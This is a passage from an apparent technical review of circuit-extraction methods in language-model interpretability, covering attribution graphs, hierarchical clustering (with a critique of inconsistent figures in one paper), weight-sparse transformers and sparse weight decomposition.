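where a_ℓ holds the feature activations, ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output, E and D are trained matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, 88 features were active per token in the research model and 235 in Haiku.

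Letting features write to later layers shortens the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders give a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders merge them into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but may misrepresent the model, which might pass the signal along step by step.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The result, which they call the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but may reach it in a different way.

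The attribution graph is a drawing of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens and the errors that the researchers added back. The weight of the edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) sums the effects of all the direct paths between the two nodes. With attention and normalisation frozen, these effects are linear, so a feature's total input is simply the sum of its incoming edges. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a weight of 1.5 to its target contributes 3 to the target's input.

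Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where the errors come from. On one prompt, a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the features behind Haiku's refusal.

Freezing attention also leaves unexplained why a model attends to a particular token. A model given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" should continue with "Sally", which it does by attending to the earlier "Sally" because that token also followed "Aunt". The attribution graph shows information flowing from the first "Sally" to the output, but it omits the more interesting part, which is why the model attended to that token.

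### Pruning the graph and grouping nodes by hand

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the matrix

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up the influence of each node on every other along paths of all lengths. Suppose an output node gets 75% of its input from feature M, and M gets 60% of its input from feature S. The path through M then gives S an influence of 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 on the output.

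The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then prunes edges in a similar way, keeping 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The threshold is a matter of judgement, as the figures show for a prompt where the model has to complete the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group". Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

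| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruned graphs for other prompts often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues group nodes by hand into supernodes. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so they group the features into one supernode.

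The right grouping depends on the prompt and on the claim a researcher wants to make. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts, and sometimes those with similar effects on the output or similar edges. They tried clustering features automatically, by what the features write to the model and by the graph's edges, but found that "no automated method was sufficient". Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) packaged the procedure as *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that can handle models of up to 14 billion parameters. Its users also group nodes by hand.

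To check a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model and see whether later features respond as the graph predicts. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers away.

Ameisen and colleagues think the field will probably need hierarchical transcoders. A large transcoder tends to split a concept into many narrow features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. This supports using several levels of description, but it doesn't show that a search should begin at the coarsest one. Their own pruning ranks individual nodes without grouping them first. For long prompts, they build the graph outwards from the most influential nodes and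 never compute the rest.

### Hierarchical Attribution Graph Decomposition

In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026), Uddin and colleagues make the most ambitious claim for searching from coarse to fine. Their method, Hierarchical Attribution Graph Decomposition (HAGD), automates the grouping and uses the groups to guide the search.

1. **Learn features.** For each layer, train an encoder that turns the activations h into a long, sparse list of features z, and a decoder that turns z into a reconstruction ĥ. The loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty that keeps most of z at zero.
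2. **Build the graph.** Weight the edge from feature i to feature j by the source's activation times a gradient, zᵢ · ∂zⱼ/∂zᵢ.
3. **Cluster it into levels.** Apply spectral clustering to merge features into supernodes, then merge those again, until a small coarse graph remains.
4. **Search downwards.** At each level, a graph neural network scores how likely each cluster is to belong to the circuit. The search opens the promising clusters and skips the others.
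5. **Check by ablation.** Ablate parts of the circuit in the model and measure the effect on accuracy.

Spectral clustering starts from a symmetric matrix W of connection strengths. With D as the diagonal matrix of W's row sums, the normalised Laplacian is

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each node coordinates. Nodes that are strongly connected to each other get similar coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm then groups nearby nodes. The result approximates a division of the graph that cuts as little connection strength as possible while keeping the groups reasonably balanced.

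A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers and updates it using the lists of the node's neighbours. HAGD uses an attention-based version, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. After a few updates, each list reflects both the node and its surroundings, and the network turns it into a score for whether the node belongs in the circuit.

Uddin and colleagues call their features transcoders, but a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input. A network that reconstructs its own input is a sparse autoencoder. The difference matters for the edges. Because a transcoder replaces the MLP's nonlinear step, the effect of one feature on the next is linear once attention and normalisation are frozen. Sparse autoencoders leave the MLP between the features, and a gradient through the MLP is accurate only for very small changes. It can miss an effect entirely, as EAP does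 when the gradient is zero.

### What Uddin and colleagues report

The main score, preservation, is the circuit's accuracy on its own divided by the full model's accuracy. The circuits here perform modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock.

| Model | Nodes | Edges | Preservation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49 | 341 | 0.97 | 3 minutes |
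| GPT-2 Medium | 71 | 623 | 0.94 | 7 minutes |
| Pythia-1.4B | 124 | 1,847 | 0.91 | 21 minutes |
| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 2,534 | 0.89 | 47 minutes |
| Llama-7B | 198 | 3,412 | 0.87 | 75 minutes |
| Llama-70B | 347 | 8,923 | 0.82 | 7.9 hours |

ACDC found a similar circuit in GPT-2 Small, with 52 nodes and a preservation of 0.95, but took 39 minutes. It ran out of memory on Pythia-1.4B. On language tasks, HAGD's circuits had between 234 and 734 nodes and preserved 0.74 to 0.88 of the models' accuracy. Preservation was highest for factual recall and lowest for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a passage.

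Uddin and colleagues also compared circuits for the same task in different models. Their transfer coefficient is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It ranged from 0.38, between GPT-2 and Llama on a pronoun task, to 0.82, between Llama-7B and Llama-70B on modular arithmetic. They take this as a sign that some computations are similar across models, but do not claim that circuits are universal.

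Several of the reported numbers are inconsistent with each other. If the results held up, they would be the strongest evidence for the hierarchical view, because the method would have found circuits of a few hundred features in a 70-billion-parameter model within hours.

### Whether the hierarchy makes the search faster

Uddin and colleagues give HAGD a worst-case complexity of O(n² log n) for a graph of n nodes, compared with O(2ⁿ) for earlier approaches. But O(2ⁿ) is the complexity of testing every possible subset, which ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning all avoid. Bhaskar and colleagues had already run Edge Pruning on a 13-billion-parameter model, though with heads and MLPs as nodes.

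The proof of the O(n² log n) bound assumes that the search follows about one branch at each level. A circuit of 347 nodes could easily be spread over dozens of clusters, and a search that opens most of them saves little time. The proof also leaves out the time needed for clustering. Computing all the eigenvectors of an n × n matrix by standard methods takes time proportional to n³, which exceeds the bound, although finding only the first few can be faster.

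The comparison with exhaustive search is harder to explain. Uddin and colleagues report that an exhaustive search of GPT-2 Small took four hours and found a circuit of 47 nodes. That search could not have been exhaustive over features, because the model's dictionaries contain about 73,700 features and there are about 10¹⁶⁹ ways to choose 47 of them. Even with only 200 candidate features, there would be about 10⁴⁶ choices.

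This affects the method as well as the baseline. The graph neural network learns from examples of correct circuits, which Uddin and colleagues say come from exhaustive search on small models or from expert annotation. Exhaustive search isn't feasible at this size, so the quality of the guidance depends on labels whose origin is unclear.

The most direct test of the hierarchy is an ablation study, in which Uddin and colleagues removed one part of HAGD at a time.

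| Version | Preservation, modular arithmetic | Preservation, question answering | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| No hierarchy | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.3 |
| No graph neural network | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.7 |
| No cross-layer features | 0.84 | 0.76 | 1.1 |
| No causal check | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1.4 |

Taken literally, the last column means that the method runs about three times faster without the hierarchy. It also means that the method runs slower without the causal check, which is hard to believe. Uddin and colleagues write that removing the hierarchy "eliminates the computational efficiency advantage" and that the causal check adds computation. Both statements would fit the figures if the column were mislabeled and gave relative speed. The hierarchy would then make the search about three times faster, which is useful but far less than the difference between exponential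 and polynomial time. The gain in preservation on modular arithmetic is only 0.02, which is smaller than the ±0.023 margin that Uddin and colleagues give for that score.

The running time for Llama-70B has a similar problem. It is 28,400 seconds (7.9 hours) in the results for modular arithmetic, but 28.4 hours in the summary of computing costs. The times for the smallest models agree in both places, so one of the Llama-70B figures is probably a mistake in units.

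### Two results that the arithmetic rules out

Some of the transfer coefficients that Uddin and colleagues report are higher than their formula allows. If two circuits have different numbers of edges, the share of edges they have in common cannot exceed the smaller number divided by the larger. For modular arithmetic, Llama-7B's circuit has 3,412 edges and Llama-70B's has 8,923, so the coefficient can be at most 0.38, but they report 0.82. For factual recall, the limit is 0.53 and they report 0.74. They match features between models by how the features' activations correlate, and the coefficients could be higher if this matching let many edges in the large circuit count as one edge in the small one. But the formula does not include such a step, and without it these figures are not evidence that circuits carry over from a small model to a large one.

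Uddin and colleagues also report that the arithmetic circuits contain waves "at frequencies corresponding to divisors of 113", where a wave of frequency k is a function such as cos(2πkx/113). Since 113 is prime, its only divisors are 1 and 113. At frequency 113 the function equals 1 for every whole number x, so it carries no information, and only frequency 1 is usable. Frequencies from 1 to 56 all give different waves, and divisors of 113 have no special role in the calculation. The description therefore does not support the claim that the circuits have an interpretable Fourier structure.

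### Preservation scores and guessing

Preservation divides one accuracy by another without subtracting what a circuit could get by guessing. This matters little for arithmetic modulo 113, where a random answer is right less than 1% of the time. It matters a great deal for WinoGrande, the pronoun task, in which a model fills a blank with one of two candidates. A circuit that guesses at random is right half the time, so its preservation is

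0.5 / (accuracy of the full model)

The weaker the model, the higher this is. A model with an accuracy of 55% gives a guessing circuit a preservation of 0.91.

Other researchers have measured how well these models, or similar ones, do on WinoGrande. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports 69.2% for Llama 2 7B and notes that each of the two answers is correct equally often in the validation set. *Pythia* (2023) reports 59.4% for Pythia-2.8B. The Pythia models closest in size to GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) have 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and both score 53.7%.

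| Model in HAGD's tests | Accuracy used here | Preservation by guessing | Preservation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 69.2% (Llama 2 7B) | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 59.4% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 Large | 53.7% (Pythia models of similar size) | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The Pythia-2.8B circuit does no better than guessing. The GPT-2 Large circuit would beat guessing only if the full model scored above 58.1%, which seems unlikely. Even GPT-Neo 2.7B, which is more than three times as large, reached only 55.5% in *GPT-Neo for commonsense reasoning* (2022). The Llama-7B circuit does somewhat better than guessing. Its preservation of 0.81 implies an accuracy of about 56%, so it recovers about 32% of the gap between guessing and the full model.

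These estimates are approximate because accuracy varies with the prompt format and the choice of test questions, but they show how much the baseline matters. With guessing as the baseline, the Llama-7B circuit would score about 0.32 and the Pythia-2.8B circuit about −0.07 on the sufficiency ratio that Marks and colleagues and the MIB benchmark use. Guessing would explain less of the HellaSwag scores, because each question has four options.

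### The limits that Uddin and colleagues acknowledge

Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that HAGD traces features only through MLPs and leaves out attention. They call this limitation critical for tasks where attention patterns are central, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. WinoGrande is such a task, so the weak results on it are not surprising.

Their features also do not explain 15–20% of the variance in the activations they reconstruct. If the unexplained part contains structured computation, the circuits lack that computation too, and Uddin and colleagues did not study what this part contains. They add that the ablation checks are partly circular. The checks assume the circuit is complete, and a feature can seem necessary because ablating it disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the task.

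Finally, they doubt that anyone can understand a circuit with 347 nodes and 8,923 edges, even though understanding is the purpose of the search. Bhaskar and colleagues had the same difficulty with a circuit of about a thousand edges in CodeLlama-13B. HAGD's levels could in principle help, since a researcher could read the coarse graph first, but only if each cluster has a function that someone can describe.

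### Other searches that start coarse

Other researchers have tested more modest forms of the idea, with more consistent results. The simplest runs a fast, rough filter before a slow, precise search. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) used EAP to discard the edges with very low scores and then ran Edge Pruning on the rest. On indirect-object identification in GPT-2 Small, with about 94% of the edges removed, the combination took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone. The circuits were almost equally faithful, with KL divergences of 0.188 and 0.190.

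The resulting circuit depends heavily on how strict the filter is. At high sparsity, EAP discards some of the S-inhibition heads, which turn the name movers away from the repeated name, because each head scores low individually. Gu and colleagues set a threshold loose enough to keep all four heads, and Edge Pruning then kept them too. They did not optimise the threshold, and they tested only one task on one small model. For a behaviour that nobody has studied, a researcher wouldn't know which low-scoring components the filter must keep.

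*APP* (Accelerated Path Patching, 2025) takes the same approach with path patching, the technique Wang and colleagues used to find the indirect-object circuit. A pruning algorithm first removes heads that seem irrelevant to the task, which shrinks the search space by 56% on average. Pruning alone leaves circuits that are too large, so APP then runs path patching on the remaining heads. This is about 60–93% faster than path patching on the full model, and the resulting circuits overlap substantially with those from the full search.

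Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, search all the levels at once. They train a mask for every attention block, MLP, head and neuron. Each mask mixes the component's clean and corrupted activations, as Edge Pruning does for edges. After training, if a block is off, everything inside it is turned off too, so that the levels are consistent. Masking nodes instead of edges keeps the number of masks down. GPT-2 Small needs 55,465 masks, whereas that many nodes would form about 1.5 billion pairs.

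On GPT-2 Small, the method took 350 seconds and 6 GB of memory, compared with 2,756 seconds and 33 GB for Edge Pruning. It also ran on Llama 3.1-8B with a single 40 GB GPU. For the Greater-Than task, it kept 9 of the 144 heads and half of the MLPs in GPT-2 Small. Its KL divergence was 0.048, close to Edge Pruning's 0.044.

It did less well on indirect-object identification, where its divergence was 0.47 and Edge Pruning's was 0.17, although its circuit was much smaller. The circuit still chose the right name 96% of the time, but by a larger margin than Edge Pruning's circuit did. One likely reason is that the training objective rewards a clear margin for the right answer as well as agreement with the full model. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their masks show which nodes matter but not which of them exchange information. Without the edges between them, a list of neurons explains little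 about how they produce the behaviour.

These studies support a weaker claim than Uddin and colleagues make. A coarse first stage can cut the time or memory a search needs, often by a factor of two to ten, if it doesn't discard components that matter only in combination.

### Reaching fine features without a coarse stage

The strong form of the hierarchical view holds that extraction can reach individual features in large models only by going through coarse groups. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, offer a counterexample. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the features of a sparse autoencoder at two points in the model over many inputs, and then predicts the later features from the earlier ones by choosing a matrix A that minimises

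‖Z_later − Aᵀ Z_earlier‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The second term pushes most entries of A to zero, and each entry that remains becomes an edge. The method needs one forward pass per input to collect the activations, and no backward passes or ablations. Yin and colleagues applied it to models of up to 9 billion parameters. On a benchmark of small models with known circuits, where the nodes were ordinary model components, the method matched the accuracy of EAP and EAP-IG using much less compute.

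CircuitLasso takes little compute partly because its edges record only which features predict which others. Two features with a common cause could therefore be joined by an edge even if neither affects the other. Yin and colleagues describe the result as a skeleton of dependencies and say that mask-based methods offer faithfulness guarantees that theirs does not. Still, a flat search can handle features at this scale, and so can the pruning method that Ameisen and colleagues applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Compute limits alone therefore don't make a hierarchy necessary, and the better argument for one is that people may need it to read the result.

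### Groups that researchers tested as groups

For people to understand a circuit through its groups, each group should do something identifiable. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated which MLP neurons had the most influence on the predicted token and kept the top five in each layer. They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together much more often than expected from their individual frequencies, and ran a community-detection algorithm on the resulting graph at six levels of coarseness.

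They pooled the groups from all six levels rather than searching down from the coarsest, because no single level suits every mechanism. They then tested each group by ablation on new prompts. A group passes on a prompt if removing it changes the prediction substantially and if keeping it preserves the prediction when almost all other MLP neurons in the same layers are ablated. Ablating the group along with those neurons must also change the prediction, since otherwise the second test would be too easy to pass.

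One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". On random prompts ending in "an", ablating the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. When the researchers instead kept these six, along with four neurons that are active on most kinds of text, and ablated the other 86,000 or so MLP neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053. Other groups complete LaTeX commands, copy a name from earlier in the text, or choose between "is" and "are" after "there".

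These tests are stricter than any that Uddin and colleagues report for their clusters, but the groups cover a limited part of what the model does. At least one group passed on 10.3% of the new prompts, and on 3.3% if the group had to account for at least twelve layers. Attention heads and the MLPs in all other layers stayed intact, so a passing group explains what certain layers contribute to a prediction but not the rest. The researchers worked out the descriptions from the prompts on which each group passed and from how the predictions changed, since ablation doesn't supply them.

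### Connection strength and role

HAGD instead uses spectral clustering, which groups features that are strongly connected. This is often the opposite of grouping them by role. In the acronym prompt, features for the word "Digital" activate features that promote the letter D, and those help to activate features that promote "DAG". The links along this path are strong, so a clustering algorithm may well put the whole path into one group, although some of its features detect a word, others promote a letter and others promote the answer. The features for "Digital" and "Analytics" play the same role for different words but have no reason to be strongly connected. Ameisen and colleagues put the three "Digital" features into one supernode because they have similar effects on the same later nodes, whether or not they affect one another.

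Researchers who want groups of features that share a function use other criteria. *ADAG* (2026) also uses spectral clustering, but groups features by how similar their causes and effects are. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model sorts features into named supernodes. It is told to separate features that represent a concept from those that make the model being studied output it.

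The heads of GPT-2 Small provide a direct check, because Wang and colleagues had already assigned roles to many of them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) linked two heads when it found at least one channel of communication between them, and weighted the link by the number of channels. A standard community-detection algorithm then divided 133 of the 144 heads into five groups of 19 to 38. In all ten runs, each with a different random seed, the five heads the paper classes as induction heads were grouped together, so connection strength captures something about function.

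But that group also included two of the three name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, every time. Name movers copy names into the prediction, whereas the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit signal that a name has occurred before. The third name mover, head 10.0, was never in the group, although it has the same role as the other two.

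## The view that the units must be readable before a circuit is extracted

Sorting components into groups does little to explain a circuit if each component does several unrelated jobs. Some researchers therefore see such polysemantic heads and neurons as the main obstacle to characterising circuits, and expect little from better searches. A search may find the 50 neurons behind a behaviour, but identifying them explains almost nothing if each also responds to a dozen other things and has thousands of connections. If each node represented one thing and had only a few connections, a researcher could nearly read the explanation off the extracted graph.

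Transcoders make nodes more readable, but they only approximate the layers they replace. Gao and colleagues add that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the abstractions that researchers chose. They instead trained weight-sparse transformers, which are simple enough to read directly. These models are the best evidence that when units are readable, extracting a circuit comes closer to explaining what it does.

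### Training a model with few weights

The models follow the GPT-2 design and learn to predict Python code. After each training step, the procedure sets all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A milder constraint leaves about one in four activations nonzero. With so few nonzero weights, a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels (individual numbers in the residual stream), which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

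The nodes are much smaller than the heads and MLPs that ACDC searches. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. The smallest MLP circuit, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one, therefore has three nodes and two edges.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, a variable name should be followed by `.add` if earlier code made the variable a set, and by `+=` if it made it a string. For each task, they learn a number τᵢ for every node i and replace the node's activation xᵢ with

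H(τᵢ) · xᵢ + (1 − H(τᵢ)) · μᵢ

where H is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, and μᵢ is the node's average activation over the training data. H is flat on both sides of its jump, so gradient descent gets no signal from it, and the method borrows the slope of a smooth curve instead. Training minimises the task loss and the number of nodes together, to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. A model gets about that loss by giving the right token a probability of 86%.

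Like Edge Pruning, this objective does not depend on what the nodes mean, so any gain in readability has to come from the model, as does the roughly 16-fold reduction in circuit size. Ablating only the circuits' few nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were also necessary. Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and improves prediction.

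### The string-closing circuit

In the circuit that closes strings with the matching quotation mark, an early MLP signals where the string opens and which kind of mark opens it. Call these signals dⱼ and cⱼ at position j. The head in layer 10 uses d as its key and c as its value, and its query at the end of the string is a positive constant q. Leaving out scale factors, the head computes

output = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(q · dⱼ) · cⱼ

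The softmax gives most of the weight to the token where d is large, so the output is close to c at that token. The model closes the string with a double quotation mark if the output is positive and a single one if it is negative. This calculation uses all 12 nodes and 9 edges of the circuit.

A description this precise lets researchers predict what the circuit will do on inputs outside the task. The formula doesn't depend on the opening token's position, so if an earlier line of code contained a string opened with the other kind of quotation mark, the head should attend to both opening tokens and mix their types. The full model might avoid this mistake in some other way, but the circuit gives researchers a reason to test for it, which a sufficiency score would not.

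Gao and colleagues hope researchers will eventually be able to trace circuits without task data, by learning what the nodes mean and then following their edges. The string-closing circuit comes closest to this. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some, but not all, of the nodes also keep the same meaning across the whole training set.

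### Bracket counting and two predicted failures

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with `]` or, if the list is nested, with `]]`. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a bracket detector. A head in layer 2 has queries close to zero, so it attends equally to every token and averages the detector over the text so far. If the text has n tokens, b of which are opening brackets, the head writes a depth signal proportional to

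b / n

A head in layer 4 uses this depth signal as its query. By default, the head attends to a "sink" that contributes nothing, but a strong enough depth signal shifts attention away from the sink, and the head then promotes `]]`.

This is a poor way to measure depth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, a flat list gives 1/20 = 0.05 and a nested list gives 2/20 = 0.10, so the model closes both correctly. But if a comment before the flat list contains a stray opening bracket, the signal might be 2/25 = 0.08, and the model should output `]]`, which is wrong. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the signal falls to 2/40 = 0.05, and the model should output `]`, which is also wrong.

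Gao and colleagues used their description of the circuit to predict two failures, and both occurred. The comment "Don't get distracted: [" made the model close a flat list with two brackets. On long nested lists, the unpruned model switched to a single bracket as the depth signal weakened.

These two predictions are stronger evidence for the description than any ablation score on the original prompts, because they concern new inputs and could easily have been wrong.

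### The work that remained after pruning

Gao and colleagues interpreted only three of their circuits, from two models, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took a researcher-day of work, which included removing leftover nodes by hand. In the bracket circuit, they also merged a few nodes that seemed redundant. They warn that merging can hide superposition, though they think it was harmless here.

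The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. A later head uses that name to locate the value and copies its type to the end of the prompt.

| Circuit | Main components | Edges to the rest of the network | Prospects for tracing it without task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| String closing | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | Optimistic |
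| Variable type | 7 attention channels | 100 | May be difficult |
| Bracket counting | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 from parts left out of the description | Likely difficult |

In the last column, the researchers say they think they could read only one of the three circuits directly from the weights, even in the simplest models available. The other two still need a task to pick out the relevant edges, and a person had to say what the nodes represent in all three. Readable units made characterisation much quicker, but it was still a separate step.

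### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Weight-sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but on the third only some of those models did. The circuits also looked interpretable, but some of them did not accurately describe the model.

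Drori pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which it had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore assemble a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, by choosing which parts to remove.

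Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned circuit than in the full model. In a circuit for sentences with two names, one attention output depended on the gender of the first name and suppressed "him" when that name was female. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of the sentence didn't depend on the first name. A description based on the pruned circuit would have been clear but wrong about the node's role in the full model.

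The pruned circuits also sometimes generalised differently from the full model. The training sentences always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could find the first person's gender directly or infer it from the second person's. Many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced a circuit that failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences.

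Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is promising. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, whereas Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits. Mean ablation might have been more faithful, but with it the circuits for choosing between "he" and "she" had about 100 nodes. A pruned circuit may therefore look simple partly because of how it was pruned. The bracket-counting description is better supported because Gao and colleagues tested it on the unpruned model.

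### The cost of sparse training, and bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of this inefficiency is fixable. For example, many neurons stop activating during training, which better optimisation could prevent. But Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, so they don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

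Bridges are a proposed way to link weight-sparse models to ordinary dense ones. A weight-sparse model is trained alongside an existing dense model, with a bridge before each attention block and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder, which maps them back. The training penalises errors in both directions. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalises predictions that differ from the dense model's. If the training works, the two models carry out corresponding computations at each layer, and a circuit in the sparse model may help to explain the dense one.

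Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model. In the bridged sparse model, they found a channel that classified quotation marks. They gave the models a double-quoted string, changed the channel to the value it would have for a single-quoted one, and carried the change over to the dense model through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. They made a similar edit to get the dense model to treat `return True` as `while True`, which is followed by a colon. This raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply.

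Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The edits show that some directions in the two models correspond, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. The bridges also don't remove the need for training compute, since the sparse model still has to learn everything it is supposed to explain. One way to save compute would be to train a bridged model only on a narrow and important kind of text, such as cases of deception or refusal.

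### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to get sparse connections from an existing model by rewriting its weight matrices. They approximate a matrix W as a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

If h is the matrix's input, written as a row of numbers, then

zᵢ = h · Aᵢ

hW ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ Bᵢ

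where Aᵢ is column i of A and Bᵢ is row i of B. Each i is a unit that reads a few entries of the input, combines them into one number zᵢ, and writes this to a few entries of the output. The factors minimise the squared difference between hW and hAB on a sample of real activations, with a limit on the total number of nonzero entries. Finding the best factors is NP-hard, so Yan and colleagues use an approximate method from model compression that updates A and B in turn.

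Yan and colleagues then rank the units much as edge attribution patching ranks edges, select a set S of the top ones, and test it by mean ablation. The keep test measures sufficiency by replacing zᵢ with its average for every unit outside S. The ablate test measures necessity by doing the same to the units in S. Sufficiency is a share of the factorised model's score, so a high value shows that the circuit explains the factorised model. They measure separately how closely that model matches the original, by comparing the two models' losses.

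They first replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small. The factorised version came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens of data, whereas the transcoder needed about a million. At matched loss, the factorised version reached the same sufficiency and necessity with far fewer edges on all four tasks. The pattern was the same in Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and in Qwen3.5-27B. Counting edges somewhat favours the factorised version, because an edge is a nonzero entry in a unit's weights and a transcoder's features can have any number of nonzero weights. But its circuits generally contained fewer units as well.

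These tests left the rest of the model intact, so the 27-billion-parameter result applies to only one matrix. The most complete test replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. The small errors accumulated, giving a loss of 3.90, which further training of the nonzero entries reduced to 3.44. A weight-sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights, trained from scratch, reached 3.45 but needed 2.88 billion tokens, compared with 20.6 million for the factorised model.

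This is a large reduction, but the weight-sparse model in the comparison kept about a third of its weights, while Gao and colleagues' sparsest models keep one in 1,000. On two of the four tasks, ablating its circuits barely hurt performance or even improved it. Beating this model doesn't show that Sparse Weight Decomposition can match the circuits that people have managed to read.

Yan and colleagues did much less to interpret their units than to extract them. For the Greater-Than task, they examined six high-ranking units, two from each of three layers. They guessed each unit's meaning from what was common to the 20 places where it was most active in a text of 2,048 tokens. Four of the six seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or named entities. Number units are plausible in a circuit that compares years, but six labels based on so little text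 are weak evidence. Yan and colleagues also ran no experiment to test whether the labels predict what the units do.

Two other experiments tested what individual units do without relying on labels. An edit based on one unit made GPT-2 slightly more likely to prefer "down" to "left" after "The opposite of up is", and barely changed its predictions on seven unrelated prompts. Ablating another unit, in the query matrix of a layer-9 head, redirected the head's attention to the first token. Both units have specific effects, but Yan and colleagues caution against assuming that every unit is independent or has only one meaning. The decomposition means circuits take less work to extract, but whether it makes them easier to characterise is mostly untested.

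### Training attention to be sparse

Attention also makes circuits hard to read, because a standard head gives at least a little weight to every earlier token. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, add a gate to every connection between two tokens. If qᵢ is the query at position i and kⱼ the key at position j, the gate Aᵢⱼ is a random draw that equals 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ) and 0 otherwise, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The head then computes

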